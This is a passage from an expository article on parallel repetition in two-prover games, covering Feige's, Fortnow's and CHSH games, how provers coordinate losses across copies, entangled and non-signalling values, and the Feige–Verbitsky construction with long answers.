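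Sources usually credit this version to Feige and Lovász, who discussed it in 1992. Holenstein calls it a slight modification of Fortnow's example and notes that Feige and Lovász had considered the same variation. In *Quantum Proofs* (2016), Vidick and Watrous call it the "Fortnow-Feige-Lovász game" and credit Fortnow, as well as Feige and Lovász, with first observing that its value does not follow the power rule.

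### Independent questions are no protection

In the three-question game, the provers' questions are correlated, so a prover who receives 1 knows the other has received 0. This might suggest that repeating the game fails to make it harder to win because each prover learns something about the other's question, and that a verifier could avoid the problem by drawing the questions independently.

Feige's game shows that this precaution isn't enough. Alice and Bob each receive an independent, uniformly random bit. Complexity theorists call a game with uniform, independent questions a free game, and Feige's is about as small as one can be, with only two possible questions for each prover.

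In some other games with independent questions, unlike in Feige's, a second copy lowers the value, but by less than expected. One is CHSH, a game from quantum physics named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Each prover receives an independent random bit and answers with a bit. The answers must differ if both questions are 1 and agree otherwise. Provers who always answer 0 lose only when both questions are 1, so they win with probability 3/4, and no strategy does better. With two copies, independence would give 9/16, but Kempe and Regev (2009), in *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers*, report a value of 5/8, or 10/16. They also report that for most games the value of the repeated game is strictly higher than independence would give.

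| Game | Questions independent? | One copy | Two copies if independent | Two copies, true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | yes | 3/4 | 9/16 | 5/8 |
| Fortnow's game | yes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Fortnow's rule, three question pairs | no | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Feige's game | yes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Shaltiel (2011) notes in *Derandomized parallel repetition theorems for free games* that the best general bounds guarantee a faster exponential decay in value for free games, where the provers' questions are independent, than for games with arbitrary question distributions. Those bounds apply to many copies, and they don't rule out a game whose two copies are as easy to win as one.

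## How do the provers gain without communicating?

In Feige's game, Alice and Bob can win two copies together as often as they can win one, although they exchange no messages and neither learns anything about the other's questions. They do this by arranging to lose both copies on the same occasions, without getting better at either copy.

### No single copy gets easier

Repeating a game never makes it easier to win, because once the questions in the other copies are fixed, the provers are playing an ordinary one-copy strategy in the copy that remains. The same reasoning limits every copy separately. If $W_i$ is the event that the provers win copy $i$, then under any strategy for $G^n$

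$$\Pr[W_i] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr[W_i \mid \text{questions in the other copies}]\big] \le \mathrm{val}(G).$$

In Feige's two-copy strategy, Alice passes in copy 1 and Bob names $y_2$. If we fix the questions in copy 2, Bob always names the same bit in copy 1, and the provers win that copy half the time whether the bit is 0 or 1. The questions in copy 2 only determine which of two equally good one-copy strategies the provers use.

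In Fortnow's game, the provers sometimes use a bad strategy in copy 1 because of the questions they receive in copy 2. Each prover answers 0 in both copies if it receives two 0s, and 1 in both copies otherwise. So when a prover receives a 0 in copy 1, its copy 1 answer is the same bit as its copy 2 question.

| Questions in copy 2 $(x_2,y_2)$ | Alice's answer to a 0 in copy 1 | Bob's answer to a 0 in copy 1 | Chance of winning copy 1 |
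|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The provers' average probability of winning copy 1 is 3/8, below the 1/2 they could achieve in copy 1 on its own. They give up copy 1 only when copy 2 has the questions (1,1). They always lose copy 2 on those questions, so they could not have won both copies anyway.

### Losing both copies at once

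The probability of winning both of two copies is

$$\Pr[\text{win both}] = 1 - \Pr[\text{lose copy 1}] - \Pr[\text{lose copy 2}] + \Pr[\text{lose both}].$$

The provers gain by raising the chance of losing both copies together, though they can't push the chance of losing either copy below $1-\mathrm{val}(G)$. In Feige's game, provers who treat the copies separately lose both 1/4 of the time, so they win both with probability $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$. With Feige's strategy they lose both 1/2 of the time, so they win both with probability $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$.

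Suppose a game has the same value $v$ for two copies as for one, and the provers play a best strategy for two copies. They win both copies with probability $v$. They win copy 1 at least that often, and by the bound on single copies they can't win it more often, so they win it with probability exactly $v$. The probability that they win copy 1 and lose copy 2 is therefore $v - v = 0$. The same argument works with the copies swapped, so the provers always win both copies or lose both.

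A second copy therefore leaves the value unchanged only if the provers can win each copy with the highest possible probability and also always win or lose both copies together. The table compares how well they do in four games when they play their best one-copy strategy separately in each copy and when they use a joint strategy.

| Game | Strategy | Win a given copy | Win both | Lose both | Win only one |
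|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feige's game | separate | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Feige's game | joint | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fortnow's rule, three question pairs | separate | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Fortnow's rule, three question pairs | joint | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Fortnow's game | separate | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Fortnow's game | joint | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 |
| CHSH | separate | 3/4 | 9/16 | 1/16 | 3/8 |
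| CHSH | joint | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

*Quantum nonlocality, Bell inequalities and the memory loophole* (Barrett, Collins and colleagues, 2002) gives the joint strategy for CHSH. In CHSH, the provers' answers must differ if both questions are 1 and agree otherwise. Alice answers 1 in both copies, unless her questions are 0 then 1, when she answers 1 then 0. Bob answers 1 in both copies, unless his questions are 1 then 0, when he answers 0 then 1.

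They win each copy on 12 of the 16 combinations of questions, the most any strategy can. They lose both copies on two combinations, compared with one for provers who always answer 1, and this extra overlap raises the number of combinations on which they win both from 9 to 10. The two copies have the same result only three quarters of the time.

In Fortnow's game, the provers have to give up some wins in each copy to win both with probability 3/8. To win copy 1 half the time, they must never both answer 1 when both receive 0 in that copy, whatever the questions in copy 2. Alice can't see $y_2$ and Bob can't see $x_2$, so one of them must answer 0 to every 0 received in copy 1. The same reasoning applies to copy 2.

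If Alice takes this role in both copies, her final bits are her questions. For any final bits of Bob's, only one of Alice's four possible question pairs is opposite in both copies, so the provers win both copies on 4 of the 16 question combinations. If Alice takes the role in one copy and Bob takes it in the other, 16 strategies remain, and the best of them win both copies on 5 combinations. Fortnow's strategy wins both copies on 6, although it wins each copy less often.

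### What a win reveals

The chance of winning both copies can also be written as a product:

$$\Pr[W_1 \text{ and } W_2] = \Pr[W_1]\cdot\Pr[W_2 \mid W_1].$$

The probability of winning both copies is the probability of winning copy 1 times the probability of winning copy 2 given a win in copy 1. This product is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12$ if the provers play Feige's game separately in each copy, but $\tfrac12 \cdot 1$ if they use Feige's strategy, as Rao and Moharrami (2010) point out in *Lecture 10 + additional notes*. Under Feige's strategy, the provers win copy 1 only if $y_2 = x_1$. Alice has seen $x_1$, so given a win in copy 1, she knows Bob's question in copy 2. Rao and Moharrami describe this as a form of communication that exists only once we condition on the win, and call it the main obstacle to proving strong parallel repetition theorems.

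Alice answers copy 2 without knowing whether the provers have won copy 1, so to her $y_2$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the verifier accepts only if the provers win both copies, so her answer in copy 2 matters only if they have won copy 1. She can therefore answer as though they have, and name $x_1$. Bob reasons in the same way about copy 1. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* describes him as hoping that his second question equals Alice's first.

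A win reveals a link between Alice's question in one copy and Bob's question in the other, but it doesn't change the distribution of questions within either copy. Of the 16 equally likely combinations of questions, the provers win copy 1 on the 8 in which $x_1 = y_2$. Among those 8, each of the four possible question pairs in copy 2 appears twice, just as it would if the bits were independent and random. The same is true of copy 1.

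In the other games, a win reveals less. Under Fortnow's strategy, a win in copy 1 means that exactly one prover received two 0s. If Alice has two 0s, she can infer that Bob has at least one 1, but not where. That is still enough for a certain win in copy 2. In CHSH, under the strategy from Barrett and colleagues, a win in copy 1 raises the chance of winning copy 2 from 3/4 to

$$\frac{10/16}{12/16} = \frac56.$$

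### Why the natural proof fails

For $n$ copies, the product becomes

$$\Pr[\text{win all}] = \Pr[W_1]\cdot\Pr[W_2\mid W_1]\cdots\Pr[W_n \mid W_1,\dots,W_{n-1}].$$

If every factor were at most $\mathrm{val}(G)$, the product would be at most $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$. The natural way to bound a factor is by contradiction. *Small value parallel repetition for general games* (Braverman and Garg, 2014) explains that all proofs of parallel repetition theorems work this way, by showing that if the provers did too well in $G^n$, they could turn their strategy into one for $G$ that wins with probability greater than $\mathrm{val}(G)$, which is impossible.

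Alice and Bob embed a single game of $G$ in $G^n$. They treat the questions they receive, $x$ and $y$, as the questions in copy $i$, and use shared randomness to make up questions for the other copies. They then use their strategy for $G^n$ to find their answers, and send the verifier only those for copy $i$.

If the provers draw the made-up questions as the verifier would, the embedding works, and they win $G$ with probability $\Pr[W_i]$. This is another proof that no strategy wins a single copy with probability above $\mathrm{val}(G)$. But to bound a factor such as $\Pr[W_2 \mid W_1]$, the provers have to make up questions for copy 1 that are distributed like the ones they receive when they win it.

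In Feige's game, the provers can't gain without communicating. Suppose Alice and Bob receive $x$ and $y$ and treat them as their questions in copy 2. Under Feige's strategy, they win copy 1 only when Alice's question in copy 1 equals Bob's question in copy 2. Alice would therefore have to make up a question for copy 1 that equals $y$, which only Bob has seen. If she could, she would name $y$, Bob would pass, and they would win a game of value 1/2 every time. If she uses a random bit instead, it equals $y$ half the time, so they win half the time.

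Making up the questions differently cannot fix the argument for two copies, because the statement it is meant to prove is false. In Feige's game, $\Pr[W_2 \mid W_1]$ is 1, not 1/2.

Rao (2010), in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, identifies two obstacles to the embedding. One is that the questions in copy $i$ may no longer be distributed as in $G$ once we condition on wins in other copies. This is easy to handle when there are many copies. If the provers win some set of copies with probability $2^{-d}$, then conditioning on those wins changes the probability of any event about the questions in a single copy by at most $\sqrt{d/n}$, on average over the $n$ copies. For example, if there are 100 copies and the provers win the whole set half the time, the average change is at most 0.1.

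The harder obstacle is that Alice and Bob must generate the remaining questions without communicating. Rao notes that even if the verifier draws their questions independently, conditioning on a win can make them dependent in complicated ways. In Feige's game, a win doesn't change the distribution of questions in either copy, so the embedding fails only because Alice lacks a bit that Bob holds.

Whether the provers can make up suitable questions depends on what each of them knows. Holenstein gives an example in which the two questions in each copy contain a common bit, and the provers win a certain copy only if the sum of these bits over all copies is even. If the provers make up the other questions without looking at their real ones, the sum is odd half the time. But both provers can see the common bit in their real questions, so they can easily choose the others to make the sum even.

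In an example from Braverman and Garg, the provers can't make up the other questions correctly. The questions are numbers, and the provers win if and only if the sum of all their questions, over all copies, is divisible by some number $M$. To make up the other questions, they would need to know the remainder when $x+y$ is divided by $M$, but Alice knows only $x$ and Bob knows only $y$. Raz and later authors repaired the embedding for large numbers of copies by choosing carefully which of the made-up questions the provers share.

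### Why asking one question at a time works

Feige's strategy requires Bob to name $y_2$ in copy 1. If the verifier repeats the game sequentially, Bob has to answer copy 1 before he receives $y_2$, and any bit he names instead equals $x_1$ with probability 1/2. Alice can still name $x_1$ in copy 2, but the verifier draws $y_2$ independently, so it equals $x_1$ with probability only 1/2. The chance of winning both copies falls to 1/4.

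Only Bob needs to see his second question before answering his first. Alice passes in copy 1, and in copy 2 she names the question she received in copy 1, so she can answer one question at a time. If the verifier questioned Alice sequentially but sent Bob both questions at the start, the provers would still win both copies half the time. Questioning only Bob sequentially doesn't help either, because the provers can exchange roles. To prevent this strategy, the verifier has to withhold the second question from both provers until they have answered the first.

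Barrett and colleagues studied the same difference between sequential and parallel play in the Bell experiments of quantum physics. In these experiments, physicists separate pairs of particles and measure them to test whether particles that follow classical rules could produce the results. The particles correspond to the provers, the choices of measurement to the questions, and the outcomes to the answers. CHSH is the best-known test of this kind. Physicists usually assume that each pair behaves independently of the pairs measured before it, and Barrett and colleagues asked what would happen if it didn't.

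They first allowed each new pair to respond to everything that had happened to earlier pairs on both sides of the experiment. This is like letting Alice and Bob confer between copies, which gives them no advantage in sequential repetition. In CHSH, their chance of winning the next copy still satisfies

$$\Pr[W_i \mid \text{all questions and answers in copies } 1 \text{ to } i-1] \le \tfrac34$$

whatever happened earlier.

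The inequality can fail if the experimenters make all their measurements at the same time. The outcome in copy 1 may then depend on the questions in copy 2, so a win in copy 1 can reveal something about those questions. In the two-copy strategy for CHSH, the chance of winning copy 2 after a win in copy 1 is 5/6, above the limit of 3/4 for sequential play.

### Average scores and perfect scores

Suppose the verifier counts how many copies the provers win instead of insisting on a perfect score. The expected number of wins is the sum of the chances of winning each copy, whether or not the results are independent:

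$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of wins}] = \Pr[W_1] + \dots + \Pr[W_n] \le n\cdot\mathrm{val}(G).$$

Playing the copies jointly can't raise the provers' average score above what they get by playing each copy separately. It can only change how much their score varies. Barrett and colleagues found that in the CHSH game, simultaneous measurement leaves the maximum expected score unchanged but makes large deviations from it more likely.

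Take 100 copies of Feige's game, and suppose the provers group them into 50 pairs and use Feige's strategy on each pair. They win each pair with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and each pair they win adds 2 to their score. If $K$ is the number of pairs they win, their score is $2K$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[2K] = 2 \times 25 = 50, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(2K) = 4 \times 50 \times \tfrac14 = 50.$$

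If they play the 100 copies separately, the average is also 50 but the variance is $100 \times \tfrac14 = 25$.

| 100 copies of Feige's game | Played separately | Played in 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wins | 50 | 50 |
| Variance | 25 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 7.1 |
| Chance of at least 60 wins | 2.8% | 10% |
| Chance of at least 80 wins | 1 in 1.8 billion | 1 in 84,000 |
| Chance of winning all 100 | $2^{-100} \approx 8\times10^{-31}$ | $2^{-50} \approx 9\times10^{-16}$ |

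Doubling the variance changes the probability of scores near the average only modestly, but it makes a perfect score enormously more likely. Very low scores also become more likely, and the provers lose all 100 copies with probability $2^{-50}$, the same as their probability of winning all 100. This doesn't hurt them if the verifier accepts only a perfect score, since 0 wins and 99 wins are both rejected.

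In Fortnow's game, provers who use Fortnow's strategy on pairs of copies win fewer copies on average than if they played each copy separately, but they are more likely to win every copy. With 50 pairs, they win 37.5 copies on average instead of 50, and their chance of winning all 100 is $(3/8)^{50}$, about 640 million times the $2^{-100}$ chance they would have playing separately.

The limit on the average doesn't by itself prevent the number of wins from varying much more widely. Provers who won all 100 copies half the time and lost all 100 the other half would also average 50 wins, with a variance of 2,500. Barrett and colleagues conjectured that with enough copies of CHSH, counting wins would still distinguish classical particles from quantum ones, even if the experimenters made every measurement at once. They had no proof, because their argument for sequential play relied on the inequality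 that fails in parallel.

Rao later settled the question for every two-prover game by proving that, for any fixed margin $\delta > 0$, the provers' chance of winning more than a fraction $\mathrm{val}(G)+\delta$ of the $n$ copies shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. The exponent is proportional to $\delta^3 n/c$, where $c$ is the length of the answers in bits, so the guarantee is weaker for small margins and long answers.

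In the proof, a hypothetical referee checks a small random sample of the copies one by one. As long as the results so far are not too improbable, the provers' chance of having won the next randomly chosen copy is not much higher than $\mathrm{val}(G)$. This limits how many wins the referee is likely to see, and because the sample is large enough to reflect the provers' score over all the copies, it limits their likely overall score too.

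Rao applies this to CHSH by setting the pass mark at 80% of the copies. Classical provers can win 75% on average, and provers who share entangled particles can win about 85%. With enough copies, classical provers almost never reach the pass mark, however they coordinate their answers, while entangled provers almost always reach it by playing each copy separately.

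## What happens to Feige's game when it is repeated more than twice?

The second copy of Feige's game costs the provers nothing, but every later copy does. Their best chance of winning falls from 1/2 with two copies to 5/16 with three and 1/4 with four. Schmidt and colleagues found the value for three copies and for every even number of copies:

$$\mathrm{val}(G^3) = \tfrac{5}{16}, \qquad \mathrm{val}(G^n) = 2^{-n/2} \text{ for even } n.$$

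| Copies | If copies were independent | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 5/16 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/32 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,024 |

The value of Feige's game decays exponentially with the number of repetitions $n$, but for even $n$, the provers do as well against $n$ parallel copies as they would against $n/2$ independent ones.

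### Pairing the copies

The provers win all $n$ copies with probability $2^{-n/2}$ by using Feige's two-copy strategy on each pair of copies. With four copies, Alice answers (pass, $x_1$, pass, $x_3$) and Bob answers ($y_2$, pass, $y_4$, pass). They win all four if $x_1 = y_2$ and $x_3 = y_4$, which happens with probability 1/4.

### Why the provers can't do better

Winning two copies takes two correct guesses, and Feige's strategy makes both correct whenever a single event of probability 1/2 occurs. The provers can't do the same with four copies, because one of them has to make at least two of the four guesses. That prover is guessing independent fair bits that only the other has seen, so the probability of getting them all right is at most 1/4.

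This argument is complete if the provers agree beforehand who guesses in which copy. But they can also choose based on the questions they receive, so that Bob sometimes guesses in three copies and sometimes in one. The full proof therefore treats each way of dividing up the guesses as a separate case.

Let $n = 2m$, and let $I$ be a set of copies. Let $W_I$ be the event that the provers win every copy, with Bob guessing in exactly the copies in $I$ and Alice guessing in the rest. Let $P_B(I)$ be the probability that Bob names a bit in exactly the copies in $I$, and $P_A(I)$ the probability that Alice passes in exactly those copies.

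For $W_I$ to happen, Bob has to choose the set $I$ and then name all $|I|$ of Alice's bits correctly. His answers carry no information about her questions, so each guess is right half the time, independently of the others. The same applies to Alice's $n-|I|$ guesses. This gives two limits:

$$\Pr[W_I] \le P_B(I)\cdot 2^{-|I|}, \qquad \Pr[W_I] \le P_A(I)\cdot 2^{-(n-|I|)}.$$

Which limit is more useful depends on who guesses more often.

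- If Bob guesses in more than $m$ copies, the first limit is at most $P_B(I)/2^{m+1}$.
- If Alice guesses in more than $m$ copies, the second limit is at most $P_A(I)/2^{m+1}$.
- If each guesses in exactly $m$ copies, the limits are $P_B(I)/2^m$ and $P_A(I)/2^m$. The probability is below both, so it is also at most their average, $(P_A(I)+P_B(I))/2^{m+1}$.

In every case, $\Pr[W_I]$ is at most $(P_A(I)+P_B(I))/2^{m+1}$. Bob guesses in exactly one set of copies each time they play, so the probabilities $P_B(I)$ add up to 1 over all sets $I$, and so do Alice's. Therefore

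$$\Pr[\text{win all}] = \sum_I \Pr[W_I] \le \frac{1+1}{2^{m+1}} = 2^{-m}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues treat the case of equal guessing differently, sorting the combinations of questions by a parity. One inequality in their printed argument is false, because Feige's two-copy strategy violates it. Averaging the two limits gives the bound they need without that step.

The proof assumes only that neither prover's answers depend on the other's questions, not that each prover's answers are a function of its own questions. It therefore holds for all non-signalling strategies, including those of provers who share an entangled quantum state.

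It also follows that if we treat two copies of Feige's game as a single game $H$, then $H$ has value 1/2 and $m$ parallel copies of $H$ have value $(1/2)^m$, as originally expected.

### Three copies

With three copies, if the provers fix beforehand which of them guesses in each copy, one of them has to guess at least twice, so they win with probability at most 1/4. They can achieve 1/4 by using Feige's strategy on two copies and an ordinary strategy on the third.

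Schmidt and colleagues found a strategy that wins with probability 5/16. The provers' questions determine who guesses in copy 3.

| | Alice answers | Bob answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | pass | 1 if $y_2 = y_3 = 1$, otherwise 0 |
| Copy 2 | 0 if $x_1 = x_3 = 0$, otherwise 1 | pass |
| Copy 3 | pass if $x_1 = 0$, otherwise 1 | pass if $y_2 = y_3 = 1$, otherwise $y_2$ |

The strategy ignores $x_2$ and $y_1$, which leaves 16 equally likely combinations of the other four questions.

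In copy 1, Bob has to name $x_1$. This is a fair bit that he hasn't seen, so he is right with probability 1/2, or on 8 of the 16 combinations. These 8 are of two kinds:

- On two of them, $x_1 = 1$ and Bob has two 1s. Alice names 1 in copy 2, which is correct because $y_2 = 1$.
- On the other six, $x_1 = 0$ and Bob has at least one 0. Alice's answer in copy 2 is then the same as $x_3$, which equals $y_2$ on three of the six.

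So after winning copy 1, the provers win copy 2 on 5 combinations out of 8.

If they have won both, they are certain to win copy 3. When $x_1 = 1$ and Bob has two 1s, Bob passes in copy 3 and Alice names 1, which is $y_3$. When $x_1 = 0$, Alice passes and Bob names $y_2$. He needs to name $x_3$, and the win in copy 2 means that these two bits are equal. The probability of winning all three copies is therefore

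$$\Pr[W_1]\cdot\Pr[W_2\mid W_1]\cdot\Pr[W_3 \mid W_1, W_2] = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac58\cdot 1 = \tfrac{5}{16}.$$

The next table shows the combinations on which they win everything.

| Alice's $(x_1,x_3)$ | Bob's $(y_2,y_3)$ = (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | win | win | lose | lose |
| (0,1) | lose | lose | win | lose |
| (1,0) | lose | lose | lose | win |
| (1,1) | lose | lose | lose | win |

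This strategy wins both of the first two copies with probability 5/16, compared with 1/2 for Feige's, but whenever it wins those two it also wins the third. The provers also give up wins in copy 3. They could win it half the time if they ignored the other two copies, but here they win it only when they win the other two. Fortnow's strategy involves a similar sacrifice.

The six questions have 64 equally likely combinations. The new strategy wins on 20 of them, compared with 16 when two copies are played together and the third separately, and 8 when all three are played separately.

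Schmidt and colleagues confirmed by an exhaustive computer search that no strategy for ordinary provers wins more often. Each prover receives one of 8 question triples and gives one of 27 answer triples, so each has $27^8$, or about 282 billion, possible functions. A search doesn't have to try every pair of functions, because once it fixes Alice's function, it can compute Bob's best reply to each of his question triples separately.

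Non-signalling provers can win three copies with probability at most 1/3. This limit also applies to ordinary provers, and those with fixed functions win on a whole number of the 64 combinations, so they win on at most 21. The computer search was needed only to rule out exactly 21.

### How many copies does a verifier need?

Suppose the verifier wants the provers to succeed less than once in a million attempts. If the copies were independent, 20 would be enough, because $2^{-20}$ is slightly less than one in a million. When the copies are played in parallel, the provers can win all 20 about once in a thousand attempts, and the verifier needs 40 copies to get below one in a million.

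To check that 39 copies aren't enough, we need a bound for odd numbers. Provers who face $2m+1$ copies, with $m$ at least 1, can use the three-copy strategy once and Feige's strategy on the remaining pairs. The proof for even numbers also adapts to give an upper bound. When one prover guesses in $m+1$ copies and the other in $m$, we replace the plain average of the two limits with a weighted one, giving weight 2/3 to the limit for the prover who guesses more often. Together, these give

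$$\tfrac58\cdot 2^{-m} \;\le\; \mathrm{val}(G^{2m+1}) \;\le\; \tfrac23\cdot 2^{-m}.$$

For 39 copies, $m$ is 19, and the provers can win with probability at least 1.19 in a million. The two bounds are always within 7% of each other, and together they show that every copy after the second lowers the value.

The verifier can therefore offset the provers' coordination in Feige's game by asking twice as many questions. Feige and Verbitsky later constructed games for which no fixed number of copies is enough.

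### Entangled and non-signalling provers

For provers with stronger resources, even the second copy lowers the chance of winning. Besides the entangled strategy that wins one copy with probability 9/16, Schmidt and colleagues found a non-signalling strategy that wins with probability 2/3, and they proved that both are optimal. With two copies, both values fall to 1/2, because ordinary provers can already achieve 1/2 and the non-signalling bound allows no more. The second copy therefore leaves the value unchanged only for ordinary provers. For the others, it lowers the value less than it would if the copies behaved independently, which would give $(9/16)^2$, about 0.32, for entangled provers and $(2/3)^2$, about 0.44, for non-signalling ones.

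| Copies | Ordinary provers | Entangled provers | Non-signalling provers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 9/16 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 5/16 | between 5/16 and 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Even $n$ | $2^{-n/2}$ | $2^{-n/2}$ | $2^{-n/2}$ |

The strategy that wins 2/3 of the time chooses among three equally likely outcomes: Alice passes and Bob names her bit, Bob passes and Alice names his, or both name a bit and both are wrong. The first two outcomes win. Whatever the questions are, each prover passes, answers 0, or answers 1 with probability 1/3 each, so neither prover's answer reveals anything about the other's question. No known physical device would let separated provers do this.

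Entangled provers can win with probability at most 9/16. In their best strategy, they share a pair of three-level quantum systems, and each measures one of them in a way that depends on the question. To prove this limit, Schmidt and colleagues used a computer to write the difference between 9/16 and the winning probability as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. According to *A commuting operator self-test for exact entanglement embezzlement* (2026), the same limit holds in a more general mathematical model of entanglement.

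The result was surprising because an earlier conjecture held that entanglement would not help in this game. It helps only when the provers can choose who guesses, since a guesser fixed by the verifier succeeds exactly half the time.

For three copies, the obvious way to use entanglement is to play one copy with the best entangled strategy and the other two with Feige's strategy. This wins with probability $\tfrac{9}{16}\times\tfrac12 = \tfrac{9}{32}$, which is less than the $\tfrac{5}{16} = \tfrac{10}{32}$ that provers can achieve without entanglement. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether another entangled strategy beats $\tfrac{5}{16}$, and the February 2026 version of their paper still lists the question. No later work appears to have settled it.

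Recent general theorems about entangled provers don't answer it either. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced an AI-generated proof that the entangled value decays exponentially for two-player games in general. If the entangled value of one copy is $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ above 0, the bound for $n$ copies, as Weisstein, in *Quantum Parallel Repetition*, gives it, is

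$$\exp\!\left(-c\,\frac{\varepsilon^{13}}{\varepsilon+\ln(|A||B|)}\,n\right),$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of possible answers and $c$ is an unspecified constant. In Feige's game, $\varepsilon$ is 7/16 and there are nine possible pairs of answers, so the exponent for three copies is only about $-0.000025\,c$.

Later that month, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Song, 2026) reduced the power of $\varepsilon$ from 13 to 3. In October, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (Jain, 2026) gave another proof with the same power. These bounds also leave a constant unspecified, so they do not settle the three-copy question, which concerns an interval only 1/48 wide, from 5/16 to 1/3.

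## Why does the number of copies needed depend on the length of the answers?

In Feige's game, the verifier can make up for the provers' coordination by asking twice as many questions, but no fixed multiple is enough for every game. Feige and Verbitsky (1996) proved in *Error reduction by parallel repetition* that no fixed number of parallel copies is enough to reduce the error of two-prover, one-round proofs from one constant to another.

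Suppose a verifier wants to reduce an error of 3/4 to 1/8. If the copies were independent, eight would be enough, since $(3/4)^8$ is about 0.10. But when the copies are played in parallel, no fixed number is enough for every game. For any number the verifier chooses in advance, even a million, there is a game whose value is at most 3/4 but stays above 1/8 when the verifier plays that many copies in parallel.

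These games have long answers. Write $s$ for the number of possible answer pairs in one copy, so that $\log s$ is the length of the two answers in bits. Holenstein summarises the result as follows. For infinitely many values of $s$, there is a game whose value is at most 3/4 for one copy and still above 1/8 after a number of copies proportional to

$$\frac{\log s}{\log\log s}.$$

Raz's theorem bounds the value of $n$ copies by an expression of the form $c^{\,n/\log s}$, where $\log s$ measures the answer length and $c$ is below 1 and depends only on the value of one copy. If the answers become twice as long, the exponent halves, and the verifier needs twice as many copies to get the same guarantee. The guaranteed rate of decay is therefore inversely proportional to answer length. The abstract of the journal version of *Error Reduction by Parallel Repetition* (Feige and Verbitsky, 2002) instead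 says that the number of rounds that suffice under Raz's bounds is "inversely proportional to the answer length", which, taken literally, would mean that longer answers need fewer copies.

### The rules

Braverman and Garg give a version of the construction that is easy to follow with concrete numbers. The verifier sends Alice and Bob independent, uniformly random three-digit numbers, $x$ and $y$, from 000 to 999. Each prover replies with a list of ten three-digit numbers and a position from 1 to 10. The verifier accepts if

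- both provers name the same position,
- each prover's list has that prover's own question at that position, and
- the two lists are compatible.

A fixed table that both provers know determines which pairs of lists are compatible. Alice and Bob can each send one of $10^{30}$ lists, so the table has an entry for each of the $10^{60}$ pairs. The designer of the game fills in the table before play begins. For each pair, the designer tosses a biased coin that comes up "compatible" a quarter of the time and "incompatible" otherwise.

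Suppose Alice receives 417 and Bob receives 062, and both name position 3. Alice's list must have 417 as its third entry, and Bob's must have 062. They can fill in the other nine entries as they like, and they win if the table marks the two lists as compatible.

In general, there are $k$ possible questions for each prover, and each list has $r$ entries. Braverman and Garg describe the table as a bipartite graph, with Alice's $k^r$ possible lists on one side, Bob's on the other, and an edge between every compatible pair. Each prover has $r\,k^r$ possible answers, so

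$$\log s = 2\,(r\log k + \log r).$$

With $k = 1000$ and $r = 10$, this is about 206 bits, or 103 from each prover.

### Ten copies for the price of one check

When the verifier plays ten copies in parallel, Alice receives ten numbers, $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$. She sends these ten numbers as her list in every copy, and in copy $i$ she names position $i$. Bob does the same with $y_1,\dots,y_{10}$.

In copy $i$, both provers name position $i$, and the $i$-th entry of each list is that prover's question in copy $i$. They therefore win the copy if their two lists are compatible. Each prover gives the same list in all ten copies, so they win all ten or lose all ten. Their lists are uniformly random, and a quarter of all pairs are compatible, so they win all ten with probability 1/4.

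The same strategy works for any $r$. If a fraction $p$ of all pairs in the table are compatible, then $\mathrm{val}(G^r) \ge p$. Provers who face more copies can split them into groups of $r$, which gives

$$\mathrm{val}(G^{mr}) \ge p^m.$$

Each answer is long enough to include a prover's questions from all ten copies, so the provers can turn what the verifier intended as ten separate checks into one check repeated ten times.

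### Why one copy is still hard to win

A prover in a single copy has only one question and has to make up the other nine entries. This gives the provers a lot of freedom. For each question, Alice has $10^{27}$ ways to complete her list at any given position, and so does Bob, and they can search the table beforehand for lists that go well together. For the example to work, this search has to be of limited use. The table needs the following property:

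*However one picks 1,000 of Alice's lists and 1,000 of Bob's, at most half of the million pairs between them are compatible.*

A typical choice has a quarter of its pairs compatible, so the property means that no choice has more than twice the typical fraction.

Suppose first that both provers always name position 1. Alice's strategy then assigns a different list to each of her 1,000 questions, because each list starts with a different question. The same holds for Bob. The provers win on a question pair exactly when the two lists are compatible, so they win on at most half of the million question pairs.

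They could also let the position depend on the question. For example, each could name position 1 for questions below 500 and position 2 for the rest. They would then lose whenever one question is low and the other is high, but they would need compatible lists only within two 500-by-500 blocks, each with 250,000 pairs. The property allows up to 500,000 compatible pairs for any choice of 1,000 lists per side, so it doesn't rule out a block in which every pair is compatible.

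Braverman and Garg's argument covers every such strategy. Each strategy defines a graph that joins Alice's question $x$ to Bob's question $y$ whenever the provers win on $(x,y)$. The provers win only if they name the same position, so all the questions in a connected piece of the graph go with the same position, and each prover sends a different list for each of its questions in that piece.

Take a piece with $a$ of Alice's questions and $b$ of Bob's. It has at most $ab$ winning pairs, because that is how many pairs there are, and at most $k^2/2$, by the property of the table. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the number of winning pairs in the piece is at most

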